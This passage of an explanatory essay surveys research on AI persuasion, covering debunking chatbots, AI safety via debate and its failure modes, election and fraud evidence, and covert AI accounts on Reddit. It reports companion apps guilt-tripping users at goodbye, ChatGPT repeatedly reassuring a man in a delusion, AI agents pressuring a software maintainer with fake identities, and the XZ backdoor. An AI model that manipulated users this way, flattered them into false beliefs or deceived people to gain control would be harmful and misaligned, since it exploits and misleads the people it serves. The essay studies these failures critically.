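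Urging caution can be rational persuasion even without new facts. If someone is sure that the attack was staged, pointing out that he has no good evidence gives him a reason to be less sure. The results fit this reading. The conversation about Trump made people doubt their theories but did not increase their trust in the official explanation, which barely existed at the time. The conversation about Kirk raised trust in the official explanation by about 5 points. However, people who promote conspiracy theories also often argue that "we don't know everything yet", and Costello and colleagues did not test an AI that used this argument to promote them.

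The AI sometimes got facts wrong here too when arguing for the true side. In 34 conversations, it told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Excluding these conversations did not materially change the immediate effects.

The researchers also looked for effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on one of his properties. People who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second event would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no difference between the groups. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically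 significant after they adjusted for who had returned for the second survey.

We can't tell from these experiments how people would respond if one of the new theories were true. Officials do sometimes hide things, and in the first week there might be as little evidence as there was after the attempt on Trump. An AI instructed to argue people out of their suspicions might then talk them out of a correct one, using only true statements about how little anyone knew.

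## Debates before judges who cannot check the arguments

In the conspiracy experiments only one AI spoke, and nobody pointed out what it had omitted. Courts handle this problem by letting the other side reply. An opponent could tell the patient about the eighteen trials that the supplement manufacturer left out of his advertisement. Debate might therefore restore the advantage that truth loses when one persuader chooses all the evidence. It is less clear whether debate still works when the judge knows much less than the debaters. AI safety researchers study this question because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check.

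### Why an opponent might help

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a general case for logical debate in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He calls violence, documentaries and rhetoric "symmetric" weapons, because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He calls logical debate "asymmetric", because in good conditions the side that is right can present stronger evidence. He expects this advantage to be small and slow, but to add up over time, while a side that relies on rhetoric should expect to win about half the time.

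Alexander's strict conditions require both people to want to be there, respect each other, stick to one question and be able to look up facts, with no audience to impress.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI with a more combative kind of debate. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the systems should learn that honesty wins. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

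In one example of such a debate, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller hears only one line of argument, not every argument for every destination. If both debaters always make their best reply, she can learn from the result which answer would survive every other line of argument.

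### A weak judge and a long calculation

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a question too long for her to work through. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total between the numbers up to 50 and the rest. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after at most seven splits she has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and sees that Alice was wrong. For a billion numbers, the same method takes about 30 splits.

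Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, to describe which questions a judge can settle. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI proposes answers, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If two AIs debate perfectly, she can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that might take an astronomically long time to solve but need only a modest amount of memory, such as working out who would win a game of Go of limited length if both players played perfectly.

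The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy for human debates. They also note that debate is useless if the debaters can lie about the evidence, such as the result of a coin toss that nobody else saw.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" avoided the problem of uncheckable arguments because the debaters could not fake their evidence. They took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, a program that identified digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

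### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments with written arguments were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages when the judges had limited access to the text.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a passage that the judge could not see. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single adviser who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges made many of their mistakes in consultancy because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has also read the passage can point that evidence out.

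Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as we would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Skill helps both debaters, but the passage they are debating still contradicts the liar's claim, and a skilled opponent can find the contradiction.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested questions where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently do better on these questions than letting the judge answer directly. The gains in the other experiments may therefore have come largely from giving the judge missing information. That would still be useful, but more argument from an opponent may not help a judge who has all the facts and finds them hard to interpret.

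### Contested claims and human judges

Experiments with reading passages test what people can learn, not how they judge arguments on subjects where they already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate made them more accurate than consultancy did. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, so debate was least helpful to those who probably had the most to correct. Human judges were 70.1% accurate, while AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

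Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false general belief that made the false statement more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed will probably believe that American policy in the 1970s supported early research into them, when it restricted an existing market. Each judge chose the statement they thought was true, read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

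The table shows the share of correct choices. The AI judges in it had no beliefs implanted by the researchers.

| Judge and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
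| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates, so their true accuracy afterwards could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also began about 10 points lower than the people who talked to a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. The safest reading is that debate moved badly misinformed people to about chance or somewhat above it. Voting helped more, but Carro and colleagues calculated those figures by combining individual answers afterwards rather than running a separate experiment.

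Debate reduced the accuracy of some AI judges, although the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. These judges often started with the right answer, so a good argument for the wrong one had more chances to mislead them. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a true or false general belief, debate pushed it further towards that belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. The judge seems to have favoured whichever side's arguments fit its belief.

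When the debaters have no hidden information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues that Carro and colleagues cite. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative alternative for weaker judges, in which the two sides reduce a complex disagreement to a simpler point the judge can verify.

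Debate may work less well when the gap in skill between debaters and judge is larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Debate did best for a given gap in skill, but the success rate fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

### Rhetoric when the other side can reply

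A debater can correct an opponent's false claim but may not be able to undo the effect of clever presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, using the same evidence and without inventing facts. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias in human judgement. Sometimes they did this for the side that was right, and sometimes for the side that was wrong.

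Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the debates included the other side's replies. Those replies were unchanged from the original debates, so the other side had no chance to point out the trick. The researchers had also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric that nobody had tested in advance would probably have a smaller effect.

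Recognising the rhetoric seemed to help, but only about 30% of people correctly identified the slanted side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, though they may have been better judges to begin with.

Speaking order mattered more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two orders were equally common, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing between two suspects. The researchers made the stories hard on purpose by choosing as the innocent suspect the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. The side accusing the true culprit therefore had little advantage for rhetoric to reduce.

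### A flaw that neither side can find

Even an unbiased judge can fail if the arguments are long. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the 2018 proposal with people as debaters and judges. They found ways to stop several evasions. For example, to counter deliberate ambiguity, they proposed letting the opponent question a copy of the AI saved when it made a statement, so the copy would not know what was said later in the debate. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

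Suppose Alice argues that a bridge design is safe with 1,000 calculations, all of which must be right. Bob has seen many similar bridges fail, so he knows that at least one calculation is wrong, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If Bob knew, he could lead the judge to the mistake in about ten splits, as with the prime numbers. Since he has to guess, his chance of finding it is about one in 1,000.

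The judge could check some calculations herself. If she picks ten at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are right even though the argument is wrong, compared with 100% for a sound argument. Passing the check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, so if she began 50% sure that the design was safe, she should now be 50.3% sure. To become 95% sure, she would have to check 950 calculations.

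The judge's position is no easier when Alice is right. A dishonest Bob can claim that there is a mistake somewhere but that he can't say where, which is what an honest Bob says when Alice is wrong. If the judge always sides with Alice, false arguments win whenever they are long enough, and if she always sides with Bob, long arguments never win, even when they are sound.

Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it splits into smaller factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater could choose some number X, claim that there are no factors below X and none above it, and conclude that there are no factors at all. His opponent knows that one of the two claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano call the example simplistic, because a judge could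 learn to distrust this kind of argument.

Such arguments were harder to spot in more realistic cases. The researchers believed they could construct them for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. The debaters had set out around 30 steps and were less than halfway through. In places the judge had to distinguish a step that was almost certain from one that was 96% likely, which few people can do. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, its conclusion is 74% likely when each step is 99% likely, but only 29% likely when each is 96% likely.

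Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a debated argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not make it wrong. They think many important decisions lack such an argument. Long experience may justify an expert in being 90% sure of something, even if the expert can't write out steps that a layperson could check. The ulcer doctor in Grossman's example had the same difficulty with his patient, and an honest opponent would not have solved it.

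### Asking the opponent for probabilities

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form that people can check. That gives up much of the point of debate, which was to settle long arguments by examining a small part of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job instead. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake and only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins.

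In the bridge example, Bob could say that each of the 1,000 calculations is 99.9% likely to be right. If mistakes are independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is, so she cannot reliably pick out a wrong estimate. Her argument fails, and Bob wins without finding the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's.

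The same tactic can defeat a true argument. If all 1,000 calculations are right, each of Bob's estimates is only 0.1 points too low, which gives Alice very little to object to, but together the errors defeat her conclusion. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the conclusion. It also requires claims that the debaters can settle.

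In software testing, a conclusion often doesn't depend on the exact probabilities of the claims behind it. Suppose Alice offers 20 independent tests of a program, and her conclusion needs only 12 of them to be reliable. The conclusion is more than 99% likely whether Bob thinks each test is 90% or 85% likely to be reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of conclusions that depend on the exact probabilities of many uncertain claims. That seems reasonable for most human disputes, but a long mathematical proof also depends on such probabilities and can still be sound.

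The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses each claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the current version, found and fixed the error. The theorem still assumes that the human judge answers the last small question correctly, and Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this.

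### Refusing arguments one cannot check

A judge can also refuse to let an argument affect her if she has no way to assess it. Alexander defended this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he wrote in 2013 and reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories, and found them obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, and the rebuttals to those, and each seemed just as obviously correct. He was in effect judging a long debate without knowing enough to check either side.

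Reading other eccentric historians helped him. Each seemed to prove his own theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so at least some of these convincing arguments were wrong. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore arguments against it, however good they sounded. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his mind.

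The rule would also protect people from a gifted persuader, whether human or machine. Alexander thinks most people follow some version of it, refusing any conclusion that sounds "weird", because otherwise swindlers and charming partners could talk them into anything. The rule goes further than sceptically discounting selected evidence, which still lets the listener learn something from it.

This protection also shuts out true arguments. What sounds weird depends on where someone grew up, and in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Alexander suspects that people who lack this protection are more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, but he adds that only they can discover that a belief everyone takes for granted is wrong.

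Suppose a patient hears 100 arguments for unusual treatments, all equally convincing to her, and ten are right. If she refuses them all, she avoids 90 mistakes but misses ten treatments that would have helped. If each mistake would cost her £100 and each useful treatment is worth £1,000 to her, she would do slightly better to try them all, even though she is right to think that each one will probably fail. But if she acts on that reasoning, a persuader can win her over simply by promising a larger benefit. Alexander mentions an extreme form, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small payment and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price.

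People can decide whom to trust instead of judging arguments, as Alexander did with the archaeologists. Doctors do something similar when they ignore an exciting new study until other researchers have repeated it and a review body has examined the results. This works only as well as the institutions do, and it means a persuader has to seem trustworthy rather than win an argument. The AI assistant that Barnes imagined, which answers checkable questions correctly until people believe its other answers too, would persuade even a listener who refuses every argument she cannot check.

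## Persuasion observed outside experiments

Most people in the experiments had agreed to take part and stayed until the end, usually for pay. Political campaigns, fraudsters and the companies that sell chatbots have to find their own listeners, who can ignore them, leave, or ask someone else. Researchers know less about persuasion under these conditions, and the best evidence comes from American elections.

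### Forty-nine campaign experiments

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) compared voters contacted by real campaigns with similar voters who were not. They combined 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine of their own. In most of their own studies, voters first answered dozens of survey questions on many subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with the visit that followed. Canvassers then gave some of them a political message and others an unrelated one, and a later survey asked how they would vote.

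The table shows the average effects from the earlier studies. A primary is an election in which a party chooses its candidate, and a ballot measure is a public vote on a proposal.

| Contact | Effect on vote (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | -0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | -0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | -0.59 | -2.52 to 1.35 |
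| Primaries | 4.51 | -1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means that contact near a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Phone calls and doorstep visits had only a slightly larger effect, 0.58 points, even after Kalla and Broockman added their own studies.

They explain these results by what voters already know. In a general election, the party label tells most people how to vote, and few Americans now hold views that would pull them towards the other party. By the last weeks, voters have also heard both sides' arguments in the news and remember the ones they care about, so a canvasser who repeats one of those arguments tells them nothing new. In a primary or a ballot measure, party labels don't tell people how to vote, so new information can have more effect.

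Opposing messages therefore weaken persuasion, but not because one side's leaflets cancel the other's. An opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the experiment, so it cannot aim its replies at them alone. Voters didn't miss the message either, since canvassers spoke to them face to face. The canvassers were also skilled, having raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. In August 2016, the same organisation raised support for the Democratic candidate for senator in Ohio, but the gain had disappeared by election day, and similar visits closer to the vote had no detectable effect.

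The chatbot experiments partly fit this account. People's views moved less in the American presidential race than on the Massachusetts measure about psychedelic drugs. But the researchers measured most of these shifts right after the conversation, and campaigns' early visits also look effective when measured that soon.

A few voters can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is near zero. Working America, the organisation behind the doorstep visits, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which groups responded, then sent its canvassers to those groups. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition would have. Their estimate comes from comparing changes in opinion among people who did and did not get visits, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Finding these voters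 also took a large organisation and months of testing.

### Few people reply

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear how many people outside a survey would choose to have long, information-filled conversations with an AI. Two figures suggest that very few would. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. And when one American campaign used chatbots to text voters in 2026, 1.7% of them responded.

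If each voter who responded moved 10 points, as people did in the British experiments, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would be 0.17 points, close to the 0.13 that Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaigning. The chatbot could be as persuasive as it was in the laboratory and still make no visible difference to the result.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's replies cost very little to produce, so most of that money must go toward getting people to talk to it.

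### Two assessments from late 2026

People disagree about how persuasive AI is now largely because they weigh these low numbers differently against the laboratory results. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes four levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and anything clearly better than them. Linch places current AI systems between the median person and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty. His broad definition of persuasion includes deception, building relationships, and changing what a whole society thinks is normal, and nobody has tested most of these in a text chat.

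Linch accepts that AI systems beat expert debaters and fundraisers in the laboratory. He also thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, because ethics rules and practical limits stop researchers from eliciting their best performance. He still gives more weight to the small effects he sees outside the laboratory.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. He calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" because people volunteer their attention, treat the AI as trustworthy, and are probably not very attached to their views if they agree to discuss them. His evidence comes mainly from the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted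 for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The election results are weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation. An AI-generated advertisement is a single message that viewers can't answer, so it tests how cheaply a campaign can make advertisements and provides little evidence of how well an AI argues. Polls also miss by several points for many reasons, and an effect of 0.17 points would be undetectable within a four-point error. The election is evidence against the prediction that AI would swing a national vote in 2026.

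Tadepalli's figures on texting are more informative. Of the voters who responded to the campaign's chatbot, 10% to 20% talked to it for an hour or more. In a list of 100,000 voters, that would be 170 to 340 people, each talking to the chatbot for several times as long as the laboratory volunteers did. Nobody has reported how much these voters' views changed.

He also points to the covert influence campaigns that OpenAI found were using ChatGPT from Russia, China and Iran. In OpenAI's first report, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Those failures fit the view that attention is scarce. However, they come from early models and only from campaigns that OpenAI caught, so they leave out any campaign that changed minds without being detected.

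### Invented identities on Reddit

One covert campaign left a record because researchers ran it. In the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to anyone who does. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling the community.

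For each post, AI models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. Some of the models saw only the post. Others also got the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In a third version, the researchers trained the model on replies that had won deltas.

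| Replies | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on past winning replies | 9% |
| Human replies | 3% |

Personal information added little, as in the British experiments. The researchers calculated that the best version outperformed 99% of the community's regular users, and they report that nobody voiced suspicion that an AI had written the replies.

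The accounts also used false identities. Linch lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash. Linch thinks the lies make the experiment more realistic, since anyone who used AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. But they also make it impossible to tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments, because no group of posts received the same arguments without the false identities.

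The comparison with humans also has flaws. The AI published the best of 16 drafts, while the 3% figure for humans covers all replies, including careless ones. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they replied to because someone later deleted them, which could have biased the results in either direction. People who post in r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and are already willing to pay attention to them, so the study cannot show how the same replies would do among people who were not looking for an argument.

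### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

Many people talk every day to companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave when users said goodbye. About four in ten replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or writing as if the character were physically holding the user back. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none, so companion chatbots can be built without these tactics.

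In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement with the chatbot after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The anger suggests some of them recognized the manipulation and stayed anyway.

The ratio of 14 is so large partly because most people write almost nothing after saying goodbye. The experiments also tested strangers in short chats, and the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. De Freitas and colleagues therefore have good evidence that manipulation can delay a small decision by a few minutes. They did not follow lonely users over months, so they don't know whether repeated delays lead to dependence or drive people away.

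### Delusions after long conversations

Some of the largest changes of belief linked to chatbots came after weeks of heavy use. In 2025 the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks and became convinced he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began to recover when he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which told him it was very unlikely to be true.

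Brooks relied on ChatGPT to check its own claims, much as a suspect alone with a detective has to rely on the detective. But Brooks could ask someone else at any time, and a single outside opinion did much to break his belief. His case doesn't show that a persuader could have chosen what he came to believe, because nobody had told ChatGPT to convince him of anything and the belief grew out of his own questions.

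News reports cannot show how common such cases are. The best available rates come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Many of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the share that OpenAI found, so any very popular product will have many users with symptoms of psychosis. To learn how many of them ChatGPT made worse, researchers would need to know who was well beforehand and compare those people with similar people who did not use it. OpenAI also measured its own product, and a small error in detecting something this rare could change the estimate a lot. The number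 of people a chatbot has talked into a delusion could be anywhere from a tiny fraction of 560,000 to a large part of it. Even the higher figure would barely change an average across all users.

### Fraud and the arithmetic of rare victims

Fraudsters make a living from messages that have almost no effect on average. Suppose one of them emails a million people, 1,000 reply, and ten eventually send $20,000 each. The fraudster has made $200,000, but the average loss is 20 cents per person. An experiment on 1,000 people chosen at random from that list would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten victims, so researchers would almost certainly conclude that the emails do not work.

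Victims of investment fraud lose money by acting on false beliefs. The FBI recorded almost 48,000 such complaints for 2024, with total losses of about $6.6 billion, or roughly $137,000 per complaint. In many of these schemes, the fraudster spends weeks or months gaining the victim's trust before asking for any large sum, much as the adversary in the trust game repaid generously before it kept the money. The fraudsters' success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people they approached, and the figures leave out victims who never complained.

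In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that fraudsters benefit from sending implausible emails. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but dealing with each reply takes hours. A ridiculous story puts off sceptical people at the start, so the fraudster spends those hours on the few who are likely to pay. An AI that could hold all the conversations for a few pence each would remove the reason to put anyone off. Fraudsters could then profitably pursue people who are much harder to fool, and a larger share of people might be defrauded even if the persuasion itself did not improve.

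### Pressure on one person

A persuader with a specific goal may be unable to look for someone easier to persuade, because only one person can grant it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a piece of software. The attempt failed. It is evidence that AI agents will use this kind of deception, but one failure is little evidence of how often it would work on other maintainers, or on the same one after a year.

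People have succeeded with a similar method. In 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. In 2024 an engineer investigating a slow login discovered that Jia Tan had hidden a back door in the software, which could have let an attacker into a great many computers.

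The useful improvements were good evidence that Jia Tan was a competent programmer, and Collin could check each one. The complaints played on his sense of obligation. Nobody can now separate the effects of the two, but together they took more than a year to get Collin, who was overworked, to share control of the project.
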